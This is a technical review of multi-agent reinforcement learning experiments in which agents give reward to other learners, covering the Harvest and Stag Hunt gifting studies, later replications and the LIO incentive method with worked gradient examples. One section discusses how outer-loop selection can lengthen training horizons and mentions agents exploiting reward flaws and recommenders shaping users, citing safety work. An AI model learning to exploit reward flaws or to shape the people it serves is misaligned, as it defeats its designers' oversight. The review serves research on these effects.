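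Removing the penalty for giving keeps agents from unlearning it, but doesn't teach them whom to reward or what for. Even a giver that calculates the recipient's next update needs some penalty. Yang and colleagues warn that without one, such a giver may hand out incentives that serve no purpose. Too large a penalty drives the incentives to zero at the start of training, before either agent has learned what they do.

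### Selection across training runs

The remaining premise is that training counts only one episode. Designers sometimes want a short horizon. *MONA* (2025), for example, leaves the future value of current actions out of training so that agents don't learn to exploit flaws in their reward over several steps. But limiting what each update counts may not be enough to keep the horizon short, because the updates often run inside an outer loop, such as a procedure that compares several trained agents and keeps the best.

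Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Their agent plays a kind of Prisoner's Dilemma against its past self. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point on the next step. The agent learns by policy gradient with a discount factor of zero, so its updates leave out the next step's reward. Agents trained this way almost always learned to defect.

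The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The agents' rewards and short-sighted updates stayed the same, but many agents now cooperated. Cooperation was more common with large populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent, and with short intervals, which allow more rounds of selection.

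Part of the reason is that the outer loop can work on a longer timescale than the updates inside it. When the researchers replaced it with one that maximised total reward over each interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. With population-based training, cooperation appeared even at one step, which they attribute to a correlation between present and past cooperation. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago and is receiving the benefit, so it scores well even over a single step. The same correlation can mislead a learner with no outer loop. In three of five runs, a Q-learner with a discount factor of zero kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

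A similar process could preserve gifts. Suppose two givers each have their own recipient, which starts at p₁ = 0.5 and learns with a step size of 0.01. The first giver always gives 1.5 for cooperation, and the second gives nothing. In the first episode, the first giver gains 0.25 from its recipient's cooperation and the second gains 1. After 34 updates, the first gains 0.335 per episode and the second 0.32. An outer loop that compared them then would keep the first. It would have kept the second if the recipients had been frozen, so under the definition used here, the surviving giver is deliberately shaping what its recipient learns.

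This works only if givers keep their own recipients. If they share them, an agent that gives no rewards still benefits from the cooperation that others' rewards produce. Krueger and his co-authors used the same idea to suppress the effect, rotating learners through copies of the environment so that the next learner collected the benefit of an agent's cooperation. This brought cooperation close to its original level, although it was still as high as 20% with ten learners and an interval of one step. The method did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender.

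In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) wanted selection to produce altruism. Their agents learned by reinforcement learning, partly from an internal reward that evolved over a longer timescale. Evolutionary theory predicts that altruism will not evolve this way if agents meet at random and each is selected on its own return, so the researchers tried matching cooperative agents with each other. They also tried giving all five players in a game the same internal reward function and selecting that function on the group's total return, which solved the dilemmas. Because this method selected for the group's return, its success does not show that generosity benefits the giver.

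It is also unclear how strong such selection is in ordinary training. *Scheming AIs* (2023) cites the result of Krueger and his co-authors as a reason to check whether training really rewards nothing beyond the supposed episode, but adds that an outer loop may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes a route to longer horizons that needs no population. A recommender may choose each item short-sightedly, using a metric such as user retention. If its operator keeps retraining it on the data it generates, its effective horizon may become as long as the longest horizon in its metrics. The paper notes that nobody had yet studied how much practical difficulties weaken this effect.

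None of these experiments let one learner give reward to another. For naive givers, selection would also have to keep up with the learning updates, which continually reduce how much they give. The population-based training that Krueger and his co-authors used copies whole policies but randomly changes only settings such as the learning rate, so it could spread giving while some agent still gave, but would have no giving policy to copy once every agent had stopped.

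## What happened when ordinary learners were given a gift action

By the argument above, ordinary learners with a gift action should stop using it, and in the first two experiments, from 2020 and 2021, they did. But in both, gifts that lowered the giver's own reward changed how the group learned before the giving stopped, mostly for the better. Much of the evidence suggests that this happened because the givers lost reward, rather than because the recipients learned from the reward they got.

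### A gifting beam in Harvest

Lupu and Precup used a version of Harvest, the apple game described above, with ten agents and episodes of 1,000 steps. An agent got a reward of 1 for each apple it ate, and an area that agents had picked bare stayed bare until the episode ended. Each agent learned with its own deep Q-network, a neural network trained by Q-learning, and saw only the area in front of it. It could fire a tagging beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. Tagging brought no reward and the tagged agent received no penalty, but the others had less competition for apples while it was away.

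The new action was a second beam with the same range, which split a gift of 1 equally among all the other agents it reached. Lupu and Precup compared three rules for what giving cost:

- **Zero-sum.** The giver lost 1 each time it gave, and could give as often as it liked.
- **Fixed budget.** Each agent could give away 40 per episode without losing any of its own reward. It could not keep what it didn't give.
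- **Replenishable budget.** The budget started at zero and grew by 1 for every two apples the agent collected. Giving was again free.

For about 1,000 episodes, agents did equally well under every rule and without gifts. Then the agents without gifts became greedy, stripped the orchard, and earned very little from about episode 1,500 to episode 3,500. They recovered by tagging each other until the number left in play was about what the apples could support. Both budget groups collapsed just as deeply and for just as long. The zero-sum group dipped only slightly and reached its best performance around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others. These curves average over only four hyperparameter settings per rule, so the exact timing is uncertain.

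Early in training, zero-sum agents often gave away more than they earned from apples, but giving later fell toward zero under all three rules. The budget agents still sometimes chose the gift action, but Lupu and Precup found that they used it to do nothing once their budget had run out. So continued gift-giving does not explain the zero-sum agents' final performance.

### How losing reward could teach agents to tag

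Lupu and Precup's main explanation is that the zero-sum rule led agents to learn tagging early. All agents acted entirely at random at first and then less and less often, so early in training they often fired their gift beams by accident. Under the zero-sum rule, this lowered an agent's reward by 1 whenever somebody was in range. The agent could avoid the loss by tagging whoever was in front of it, since the two beams had the same range. When apples later became scarce, agents trained under this rule only had to tag more often, whereas agents in the other groups still had to learn how the tagging beam worked.

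The tagging data fit this. In the zero-sum group, the number of agents in play fell much earlier than in the other groups. Yet for most of the period when the other groups were collapsing, zero-sum agents fired the tagging beam only about a quarter as often as agents without gifts, so they must have been aiming better.

Q-learning makes the motive in this explanation harder to accept. A standard Q-network estimates an action's value as if the agent will choose the best available action at every later step. That estimate leaves out gifts the agent will later give through random exploration, so a Q-network with accurate estimates would assign no value to preventing them. A learner that estimates the return from its actual behaviour, including random actions, would have this incentive. If such a learner chose at random among ten actions, it would fire the gift beam once every ten steps on average.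 Tagging the only other agent in range could then save it up to 2.5 in reward over the next 25 steps.

The Harvest agents' estimates were far from accurate early in training, so something like this motive may still have arisen by mistake. For example, a network that has learned to predict a loss from giving when others are near might also lower its estimates for other actions in the same situation, which would make being alone more attractive.

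Lupu and Precup's second explanation doesn't depend on the motive. They conjecture that the same part of the network learns the range of both the gifting and tagging beams. When a zero-sum agent gifts, it loses reward if and only if someone is in range, so every accidental gift gives it information about distance that it can use for tagging. A budget agent doesn't get this information, because its reward is the same whether or not its gift reaches anyone.

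In both versions, the giver's loss explains the collapse. The budget groups are only a partial check on this. Their gifts also reached recipients and did not prevent the collapse, but the budgets limited how much an agent could give. An agent acting at random for 1,000 steps would use up a budget of 40 well before the end.

### Did gifts make agents less greedy?

Lupu and Precup did find some evidence that gifts affected how agents gathered apples. They saved copies of the agents throughout training and tested them with the tagging and giving beams disabled. Every group eventually became too greedy to keep the orchard alive. This is expected, because without tagging, an agent that leaves an apple is mostly leaving it for someone else. But between about episodes 1,500 and 3,000, the zero-sum agents were less greedy than the others and sometimes left isolated apples alone. Their rate of giving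 had levelled off as they started to become greedy, and Lupu and Precup believe the agents were using gifts to encourage restraint.

If that is right, the gifts changed what recipients learned in a way that benefited the givers. The test with disabled beams shows that the zero-sum agents had learned more restraint, but not whether they learned it from the gifts. Direct evidence would be that agents received more gifts after leaving apples than after eating them, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

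A simpler explanation is that the zero-sum agents had been tagging effectively since early in training, so they had learned to gather in a less crowded orchard. There, an apple left to help others grow is more likely to still be there later, so restraint earns more reward. The test described earlier, in which the giver still gives up reward but the recipient doesn't learn from the gift, could distinguish between the two explanations.

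The design also made it difficult to reward restraint. The beam gave the same share to everyone in range, whether greedy or not. Actions were private and all agents looked alike, so a recipient couldn't tell who had given it something and couldn't return the favour. Lupu and Precup cite a result from biology that reciprocal altruism needs many opportunities to help and a way to identify cheaters, and they note that Harvest had no way to identify cheaters.

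*History Matters* (Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how agents can lose reward when they can't tell who has helped them. Agent A can first give up 0.1 to bring agent B a reward of 1. B can then bring A a reward of 9 at no cost to itself. If B's choice can depend on what A did, there is an equilibrium in which A helps and B helps in return, with expected returns of 8.9 for A and 6 for B. If B's choice can depend only on the current state of the game, which doesn't record A's help, B gets 5 in every deterministic equilibrium that Lu and colleagues found. They propose tracking a balance of virtual money, separate from reward, as a compact record of past help.

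### Gifts in Stag Hunt

*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, the source of the proof about one-shot games above, also tested learners in games small enough to analyse. Most of the experiments used Stag Hunt, in which two players who hunt together get 2 each. A player who forages gets 1 whatever the other does, and a player who hunts alone gets a negative reward.

Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium here. Two agents that both hunt have no reason to stop, so they don't need continued gifts. Reaching that equilibrium is hard because hunting is worthwhile only if the partner is very likely to hunt too. If the partner hunts with probability h and the reward for hunting alone is −6, the average reward for hunting is 2h − 6(1 − h), which exceeds the reward of 1 for not hunting only if h is above 7/8.

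Each agent was again a deep Q-network. It chose whether to hunt or forage and, at the same moment, whether to give its partner 10 of its own reward. The researchers trained 1,024 pairs with random starting networks in each setting and counted how many ended up hunting together:

| Stag Hunt version | Reward for hunting alone | Hunting pays if the partner hunts more than | Pairs that learned to hunt, without gifts | Pairs that learned to hunt, with gifts |
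|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | −10 | 91.7% of the time | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Medium risk | −6 | 87.5% of the time | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Low risk | −2 | 75% of the time | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Medium risk, 10 rounds | −6 | depends on later rounds | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts made a large difference where hunting alone was heavily penalised, although about four in five pairs still ended up foraging. At low risk, gifts seem to have done slight harm, with the share of pairs that learned to hunt falling from 25.4% to 22.0%. The paper suggests that the extra actions made exploration harder and that uncertainty about the partner favours the safe choice. The drop is about 1.8 standard errors, though, so it could be chance. In medium-risk games with more players, the share of groups that learned to hunt rose with gifts from 7.8% to 12.1% for three players and from 5.1% to 7.4% for four.

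Exploration early in training can explain the results without gifts. The agents at first chose a random action 30% of the time. Half of those actions were foraging, so even a partner that preferred to hunt did so only 85% of the time. That made hunting worthwhile at low risk, but at medium and high risk it couldn't be worthwhile until the agents explored less. By then most had probably settled on foraging. The low-risk figure of 25.4% is also close to one in four, the chance that two networks with random initial preferences both start out preferring to hunt.

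### Do gifts make hunting less risky?

The paper attributes its results to gifts lowering the recipient's risk and so encouraging it to hunt. This seems plausible, since an agent that hunts alone in the medium-risk game gets −6, but a gift of 10 raises that to 4.

An agent that hunts alone would have received the same gift if it had foraged, for a total reward of 11. Hunting alone is worse than foraging by 7 with or without the gift. The gift therefore has no effect on the agent's expected gradient, like any reward that doesn't depend on the recipient's action.

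The same paper contains a model for checking what gifts do instead. Each agent has four options (hunt, forage, and each of these with a gift) and a parameter for each option, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. Both agents follow the exact gradient of their expected reward. The researchers computed where the agents end up from many starting points and found that gifts helped at all three risk levels, and that larger gifts helped more.

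Because received gifts cancel in this model, the improvement has to come from the giver's side. Under the exact gradient, an option's logit changes at a rate equal to

(probability of the option) × (its expected reward − the policy's average expected reward).

Let g be the value of a gift. An agent that gives with probability P(gift) loses g × P(gift) on average. Compared with that average, hunting without a gift and foraging without a gift both look better by g × P(gift), because neither involves the loss. This advantage raises the logit for hunting in proportion to P(hunt) and the logit for foraging in proportion to P(forage), where both probabilities count only the options without a gift. The gap between the two logits therefore gets an extra rate of change of

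**g × P(gift) × (P(hunt) − P(forage)).**

The giver's loss thus strengthens whichever option is already more likely. Nothing in the expression depends on the partner, so the agents would learn the same thing if every gift were thrown away.

In Stag Hunt this bias happens to be useful, because it can lead some pairs to hunt when they would otherwise forage, and there are few pairs it could harm. Suppose both agents are more likely to hunt than forage, but not likely enough for hunting to earn more on average. At medium risk, that means hunting between 50% and 87.5% of the time. The game's own rewards push them toward foraging, while the loss from giving pushes them toward hunting. If they start below 50%, the loss also pushes them toward foraging, where they would have ended up anyway.

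For example, suppose both agents start by hunting 80% of the time and giving 10 in 20% of rounds, whether they hunt or forage. The rewards of the game change the logit gap at a rate of −0.15, and the loss from giving adds 0.96. Giving becomes rarer as they learn, but by the time it has nearly stopped, both agents hunt more than 87.5% of the time, so hunting earns more than foraging. Without gifts, the same pair would have ended up foraging. If the agents start by hunting 70% of the time, the initial rates are −0.47 and 0.64. The gap still moves toward hunting at first, but the agents stop giving too soon and end up foraging.

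This also explains why larger gifts help more in the model. It predicts that the bias should do harm in games where the better option needs less than a 50% chance that the partner will cooperate.

The paper's experiments include such a game, called Assurance. If both agents choose the first option, they get 2 each. If both choose the second, they get 1 each, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. The first option is better if the partner chooses it more than a third of the time. Suppose both agents start by choosing it 40% of the time. Without gifts, they reach the better outcome. If they also start by giving 10 in a fifth of rounds, as before, they reach the worse outcome in the exact-gradient model, because the second option starts out more likely and the loss from giving makes it even more likely.

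Gifts had the opposite effect on the Q-learners. In Assurance, they raised the share of pairs reaching the better outcome from 56.8% to 63.3%, or by about three standard errors. The bias in the exact-gradient model therefore can't fully explain how gifts affected the Q-learners.

One possible explanation is noise. Received gifts cancel out only on average, and a single gift can still throw off a value learner's estimates, as in the earlier example. When the agents explore 30% of the time, an agent that prefers not to give still gives in 15% of rounds. Its partner's reward therefore jumps by 10 about once every seven rounds, a standard deviation of about 3.6, while hunting together yields only 1 more than foraging. Without gifts, foraging always yields 1, so an agent that has hunted alone a few times has good reason to keep foraging. With gifts, the estimate for foraging also fluctuates, and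 some pairs may hunt together long enough for hunting to become worthwhile.

This is a guess, but it would fit two of the results. Without gifts, the share of pairs that learned to hunt ranges from 0% to 25.4% depending on the risk, while with gifts it is always close to one in five, as if random payments of 10 had outweighed the differences between the games. The paper also finds that higher-risk games need larger gifts. One could test the guess by comparing ordinary gifts with a version in which the giver loses 10 and nobody gets anything, and with another in which random payments of 10 come from outside the game.

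The cancellation doesn't hold in the repeated game, where each agent sees what its partner did in the previous round and can reward the partner for hunting. This may partly explain the rise from 0.0% to 19.7%. The paper doesn't break down gifts by what the partner had just done, and it describes its work on repeated games as preliminary.

### What later experiments found

Later researchers mostly used gifting as a baseline for their own methods, so their results are a fairly independent check on the earlier ones. These later results have been less favourable to gifting.

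Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, trained groups of two, four and eight policy-gradient agents, with five runs per setting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they added a step after the moves in which agents could give each other reward. In principle, this lets an agent reward a partner that has just cooperated, but the episode then ends, so the giver can't gain anything from the gift before its next update. In both this game and Cleanup, agents that could give gifts ended up at the same kind of poor equilibrium as agents that couldn't. In a traffic game where cars had to make way for an ambulance, the researchers adjusted the setup in gifting's favor, lowering the maximum gift because gifting worked better that way.

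Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024) came closest to replicating the Harvest experiment, in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They tested zero-sum gifts and the replenishable budget with actor-critic learners, which use a policy-gradient method with a second network to estimate the baseline, and ran each setting 20 times. With six agents in Harvest, gifts made little difference. With twelve, both kinds of gift led to slightly higher rewards and slightly less tagging than ordinary learning. But performance in all these groups rose at first and then gradually declined as agents tagged each other to get the apples for themselves.

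The sharp contrast between zero-sum and budget gifts in Lupu and Precup's experiment did not reappear. The learning algorithm may be part of the reason. An actor-critic learner does count its own accidental gifts in its return, so it has an incentive to tag others out of range, but the agents with zero-sum gifts tagged slightly less than ordinary learners. If the 2020 result came from Q-networks learning the range of two identical beams, there is no strong reason to expect it with another algorithm or another way of delivering gifts. The comparison is also inexact because episodes were only 250 steps long and agents could see in all directions.

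Results in the other games were worse. In a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for 150 rounds, with the payoffs used throughout this text, agents with either kind of gift ended up defecting against each other. Together the two agents got −4 per round, compared with −3 for agents that choose at random. Phan and colleagues also used a game in which agents collect coloured coins for a reward of 1 each. Taking a coin of another agent's colour lowers that agent's reward by 2, but an agent that only considers its own reward takes every coin it can reach. Agents with and without gifts both did about as well as random agents in pairs, and significantly worse than random agents in groups of four.

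Kölle and colleagues ran the newest of these tests. In the repeated Stag Hunt, agents with zero-sum gifts never learned to hunt after seeing their partner hunt. In Chicken, where each player wants to be the daring one but both do badly if neither backs down, one agent with zero-sum gifts ended up exploiting the other almost all the time. Agents with free gifts improved late in training.

The Stag Hunt result does not necessarily contradict the 19.7% in the earlier experiment, because the two had little in common beyond the basic game. Kölle and colleagues used quantum circuits and far fewer training runs. They also chose the low-risk version, where the 2021 experiment showed no benefit in a single round, and their gifts were worth 1 instead of 10. If gifts work for Q-learners mainly by adding noise, a gift of 1 may have been too small to matter.

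## Learning what to pay by differentiating through the recipient's update

In these experiments, giving was an action in the giver's policy, so the learning algorithm evaluated each gift by the reward that followed in the same episode. Yang and colleagues' agent, LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others), instead plays the game with an ordinary policy and chooses its gifts with a separate incentive function. It trains the incentive function by calculating how each gift changes the recipient's next update.

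### An incentive function beside the policy

The incentive function is a neural network with its own parameters, η. It takes the agent's observation and the actions that all the other agents have just chosen, and it outputs one payment for each of those agents, so a LIO agent can't pay itself. A squashing function keeps every payment between zero and a cap, so the agent can't fine anyone. Yang and colleagues set the cap at 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and at 2 in Cleanup, so that a payment could outweigh whatever the recipient loses by cooperating.

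Because the network receives the recipient's action before it pays, it can reward cooperation and withhold payment for defection within a single round, but it has to learn to do this. An untrained network of this kind pays roughly half the cap whatever the recipient does, so on average a policy-gradient recipient learns nothing from the payments. In Cleanup, the researchers made the task easier by giving the network only a record of which agents had just used their cleaning beams, instead of all their actions.

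An LIO agent trains its policy by policy gradient on rewards from the environment and from other agents. A separate set of parameters determines the rewards it gives, so the agent can train those parameters on an objective that includes what happens after the recipient's update.

### One round of training

Each round of training takes two episodes:

1. All agents play an episode with their current policies, and their incentive functions make payments.
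2. Each recipient adds the payments it received at each step to its environment reward for that step.
3. Each recipient j takes a policy-gradient step on these totals, which changes its parameters from θⱼ to θ̂ⱼ.
4. All agents play a second episode with the updated policies.
5. Each giver changes η so as to increase its environment return in the second episode minus α times the payments it made in the first.

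Here α is the cost coefficient, which the researchers choose. The environment return excludes any payments the giver receives, because the giver's policy already learns from them.

The second episode measures the effect of the rewards given in the first, much as a researcher fits a model to one data set and checks it on another. Yang and colleagues also tried reusing the first episode, with a statistical correction for the change in policy. The giver then earned less, its results varied more, and it gave away more reward than it needed to.

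### The two factors in the gradient

For the last step, the giver needs to know how its return in the second episode depends on what it paid in the first. Its payments can affect that return only through the recipients' updated parameters. With J for the giver's environment return in the second episode, the chain rule therefore gives

∇_η J = Σⱼ (∇_η θ̂ⱼ)ᵀ · ∇_θ̂ⱼ J.

The first factor measures how much the recipient's updated parameters would change if the incentive function changed slightly. With β as the recipient's step size, oₜ as what it observed and Gₜ as its return including payments, the policy-gradient rule gives

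∇_η θ̂ⱼ = β · Σₜ ∇log πⱼ(aₜ | oₜ) · (∇_η Gₜ)ᵀ.

The second factor is how much the giver's return would change if the recipient's parameters changed. The giver estimates it from the second episode using the ordinary policy gradient formula, but with the recipient's action probabilities and the giver's own return. In Cleanup, the first factor would be the extra cleaning that a higher reward for cleaning produces, and the second would be the extra apples the giver collects as a result.

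The giver has to know or model the recipient's learning rule, but it doesn't need a model of the game. Standard software can calculate the product automatically if the program records how the payments entered the recipient's update. The sum has one term per recipient, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of agents.

The first factor is zero if the recipient stops learning, because β is then zero, and the second is zero if the recipient's behaviour makes no difference to the giver. In both cases only the cost is left, and the payments fall. LIO therefore meets the definition of deliberate shaping used here, but the agent doesn't have to discover that payments affect learning. The researchers built that effect into its calculation, and the agent learns what to pay for and how much.

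### One update in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose player 2 pays player 1 an amount x for cooperating and y for defecting, and player 1 adjusts its probability of cooperating directly. After one update,

p̂₁ = p₁ + β(x − y − 1).

Player 2's environment reward in the second episode is −2 − p̂₂ + 2p̂₁, so it rises by 2 for each unit increase in player 1's cooperation, p̂₁. Its slope is therefore 2β in x and −2β in y.

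With β = 0.01, p₁ = 0.5, x = 1.5 and y = 0, the update raises p₁ to 0.505. If x had been 1.6, p₁ would have risen to 0.506 and player 2 would have earned 0.002 more, which matches the slope of 0.02. If α is zero and player 2 also uses a step size of 0.01, player 2 raises x to 1.5002.

In the same position, the naive giver from the earlier example lowers its payment to 1.495. This change is 25 times as large as LIO's and in the opposite direction, because paying slightly more loses the naive giver 0.5 per unit of increase but gains LIO only 0.02.

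### A proof in which payments are free

Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in this game. The proof applies the calculation above in both directions. Each update raises the payment for cooperation and lowers the payment for defection by a fixed amount, so the gap between them keeps growing. Once it exceeds 1, both players learn to cooperate. Their version also includes factors for discounted repetition, but these affect only the speed of convergence.

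The cost coefficient doesn't appear in the proof, and the researchers also set it to zero in their Prisoner's Dilemma experiment. The proof therefore concerns a giver that loses nothing by giving rewards. This giver still learns to reward cooperation more than defection, which a naive giver has no reason to do when giving is free. But the proof gives no reason to expect LIO to give up any of its own reward.

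Free payments can also grow too large. In the proof they grow without limit, and in the experiment they can reach 3. This does no harm if two LIO agents pay each other equally. But if a LIO agent defects and pays a naive learner 3 each time the learner cooperates, the LIO agent gets −3 per round after subtracting the payment, which is worse than the −2 from mutual defection.

The proof also omits the constraint that a probability can't fall below zero. Suppose both players start with a one-half probability of cooperating and pay nothing, with all step sizes at 0.01. They stop cooperating after about 50 updates, when the gap between the two payments has reached only 0.02. If p₁ stays at zero, a slightly higher payment would still leave it at zero after the next update, so player 2 calculates no gain from paying more and both players keep defecting.

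With the logistic parameter θ from the first example, p₁ never reaches zero, but payments can still lose most of their effect. One exact update changes p₁ roughly in proportion to (p₁(1 − p₁))². A payment therefore has about 1/28 as much effect when player 1 cooperates 5% of the time as when it cooperates half the time.

When the giver learns from samples, the recipient has to try cooperating before the giver can learn anything about rewarding it. For this reason, Yang and colleagues forced all agents to explore. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents chose every action at random at first, and the share of random actions fell to 1% over training.

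### How the cost coefficient can stop the payments

With a cost coefficient α, player 2's slope in x becomes 2β − αp₁. It raises the payment for cooperation only if

**α < 2β/p₁,**

which is 0.04 when β = 0.01 and p₁ = 0.5. The slope in y is −2β − α(1 − p₁), so payments for defection fall at any α.

Charging the giver for its payments in full means setting α to 1, which is 25 times the threshold. Player 2 would then lower x by 0.0048 per update, almost as fast as the naive giver's 0.005. Calculating the recipient's next update makes very little difference here, because the giver is charged the full payment but counts the gain from only one later episode.

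A small α partly makes up for this. If a change in player 1 lasts for K episodes, the total gain from it is K times the gain from one episode. A giver that counted all of that gain could also count the full amount of reward it gives away, and it would make the same decision as a giver with α = 1/K that counted only one episode. Setting α to 0.001 is like assuming that each change lasts 1,000 episodes. This may be reasonable in a long training run, but the researchers have to make the assumption for the giver.

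Yang and colleagues found that cost coefficients of 0.001 and 0.0001 worked well. When a larger one drives payments to zero, they attribute it to the timing problem described earlier. The drop may also have a second cause. Above the threshold, even a giver that already knows exactly how the recipient learns will lower its payments, so more time wouldn't help. Yang and colleagues propose a mechanism that would keep the cost from eliminating payments before their effect is measurable, but the giver could still stop paying later.

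The threshold of 0.04 applies only to this simple case. If each episode had five rounds, one update would move p₁ five times as far, and the threshold would be 0.2. With the logistic parameter, the threshold falls to 2βp₁(1 − p₁)², which is at most about 0.003 at the same step size. At α = 0.001, player 2 would then raise its payment only while player 1 cooperates between about 6% and 74% of the time. Below that range, payments hardly change player 1's behaviour, and above it, most of the payment goes to cooperation that would have happened anyway.

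The threshold can also make cooperation unstable. In the earlier case where player 1 adjusts p₁ directly, setting α to 0.03 makes the payment x rise while p₁ is below two thirds and fall while it is above. Starting from p₁ = 0.5 and x = 1.5, player 1 cooperates all the time after about 100 updates. Player 2 then slowly cuts the payment to 1 over about 5,000 more updates. Below 1, the payment no longer covers what player 1 loses by cooperating, so cooperation drops to about one third before the payment recovers and restores cooperation. The cycle repeats about every 3,600 updates.

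It is hard to tell from α alone how much the cost mattered in the experiments. Yang and colleagues set α to 0.0001 in Cleanup and to 1 in Escape Room, a small game where one agent must accept a penalty for pulling a lever before another can leave through a door. An α of 1 nominally counts the cost in full, but the researchers trained the cost term with its own copy of Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. Multiplying the cost by a constant therefore makes almost no difference to the steps. The balance between cost and gain depended mostly on the learning rate for the cost, which was a tenth of the rate for the gain.

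### Who bears the cost

The cost affects only the incentive function, and the policy learns as if payments were free. Yang and colleagues argue that the policy doesn't decide what to pay and so shouldn't lose reward for it. With an ordinary gift action, the policy does make that decision and should bear the cost.

This reasoning holds for a single step, but over a longer episode the payments depend partly on the policy. The agent's actions affect what it observes later and what the recipients do, and the incentive function uses both to set payments. If the policy is trained without the cost, training does not discourage the agent from entering situations where it has to pay a lot.

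Yang, Wang and colleagues explain in a later paper, *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2022), why a method like this needs a separate cost term. The giver learns from its reward in the episode after the payment, so subtracting the payment from its reward in the episode where it pays would not affect training. They subtract payments from the score when they test the trained system, so that comparisons with other methods are fair.

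During training, the recipient of a LIO payment learns from the full amount, while at α = 0.0001 the giver's objective falls by one ten-thousandth of it, so the payments are not zero-sum. *D3C* (2020), which proposes another way to reduce the losses from selfish learning, describes the penalty as an attempt to keep the budget approximately balanced, but a coefficient that small can't do much to balance it. To find out whether paying benefits a LIO agent, an experimenter would have to subtract the full payments from its return afterwards.

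### How LIO differs from LOLA

Foerster and colleagues' LOLA also multiplies two factors, the effect of the partner's parameters on the agent's return and the effect of the agent's own parameters on the partner's update. But the agent's parameters in LOLA are those of its policy, so any change that influences the partner also changes how the agent plays. The policy therefore has to earn reward and shape the partner at the same time. LIO's incentive function, by contrast, can change without affecting the agent's moves.

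In the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, ordinary moves can't change what the partner learns, so LOLA's second factor is zero and LOLA learns to defect like a naive learner. LIO can still influence its partner by giving it rewards.

The two methods also differ in when they measure the effect. LOLA uses a linear approximation to estimate what the partner's next update will do before it happens, and leaves out one of the ways its own policy affects that estimate. LIO waits for the recipients to update and then plays another episode with their new policies, which Yang and colleagues say makes the estimates more accurate and less variable. The term that LOLA leaves out would be zero in LIO, because the rewards an agent gives don't directly enter its own environment return.

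Payments also avoid part of the problem that *COLA* identified in pairs of LOLA agents. A LIO agent updates its policy by ordinary policy gradient and takes the payments it receives as given. If two LIO agents each assume that the other's policy learns this way, both are right, but neither accounts for changes in the other's incentive function, which is also learning. Yang and colleagues leave open how to analyse a system in which agents learn policies from rewards that keep changing.

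### What the giver has to know

In its basic form, LIO has access to every recipient's policy parameters and gradients. *D3C* objects that each LIO agent needs the action policy, payment policy and return of every other agent, which makes the method hard to scale and decentralise. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan et al., 2026) also notes that LIO learns its incentive function under full observability.

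Yang and colleagues also built a decentralised version. At the end of each episode, the giver estimates the recipient's policy by finding the parameters that make the recipient's actions most probable given its observations. It then applies a simulated policy-gradient update to this estimate, using the recipient's rewards, and differentiates through that update instead of the real one. This version also solved Escape Room, though it learned more slowly.

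The decentralised giver still needs the recipient's observations, actions and environment rewards, or good estimates of them, and it has to know that the recipient learns by reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues argue that this is not very restrictive, because an agent would need the same information to reward others sensibly anyway. That seems too strong, since player 2 can reward player 1 for cooperating if it sees that player 1 cooperated, even without knowing what player 1 observed or what rewards it got from the environment.

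Player 1's environment reward doesn't depend on what player 2 pays, so it drops out of ∇_η Gₜ. With a plain policy gradient, player 2 needs to know that reward only to predict player 1's updated parameters. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, player 2 doesn't need even that prediction, because the slope in x is 2β wherever p₁ ends up, as long as it stays between zero and one.

The step size matters more. If α is zero, a wrong guess about β only changes how fast the payments grow, but if α is positive, it can also change their direction. Suppose α is 0.02 and player 2 believes that β is 0.01 when it is really 0.001. At p₁ = 0.5, player 2 calculates a slope of 0.01 and raises the payment, but the true slope is −0.008.

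A decentralised giver could keep rewarding a recipient that had stopped learning, because the giver would still be simulating the recipient's updates. The freezing test described earlier would then suggest that the giver isn't shaping deliberately, when in fact its model of the recipient is wrong. A fair test would also have to stop the simulated recipient from learning.

The method also depends on the recipient's update rule. LIO assumes a policy-gradient recipient, but Yang, Wang and colleagues outline an extension to Q-learners. The extension treats the Q-learner as choosing actions with probabilities that rise smoothly with their estimated values, and differentiates through the update to those estimates.

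Finally, someone has to choose the cap on payments to suit the game. Altmann and colleagues found that LIO cooperated well in the Prisoner's Dilemma with its usual payoffs, but did worse when they rescaled all the payoffs. They attribute the drop to payments whose size depends on the scale of the rewards. The cap alone could also cause it, because if every payoff were four times as large, cooperating would lower player 1's own reward by 4, and no payment up to 3 could make up for that. Kong and colleagues similarly complain that the hand-set scale makes LIO difficult to carry over to new environments.

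### Looking further than one update

LIO considers only how rewards affect the recipient's next update, so it can miss gains that take several updates to appear. For example, suppose a giver receives 10 only if two recipients both cooperate, which they do independently with probabilities q₁ and q₂. Raising q₁ increases the giver's expected reward by 10q₂ per unit, and raising q₂ increases it by 10q₁. If both probabilities are 0.01, each rate is only 0.1. The giver then has almost no incentive to reward either recipient, although rewarding both for long enough could bring it nearly 10 per episode.

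Yang and colleagues suggested differentiating through a whole series of recipient updates while the incentive function stays fixed. Yang, Wang and colleagues later wrote out this version for a planner outside the game, which differentiates through M agent updates, but they set M to 1 in all their experiments. They argue that waiting for the agents to finish learning would take far too many episodes. They also say it isn't clear that knowing where the agents would end up under each intermediate incentive function would give the best direction for improving it.

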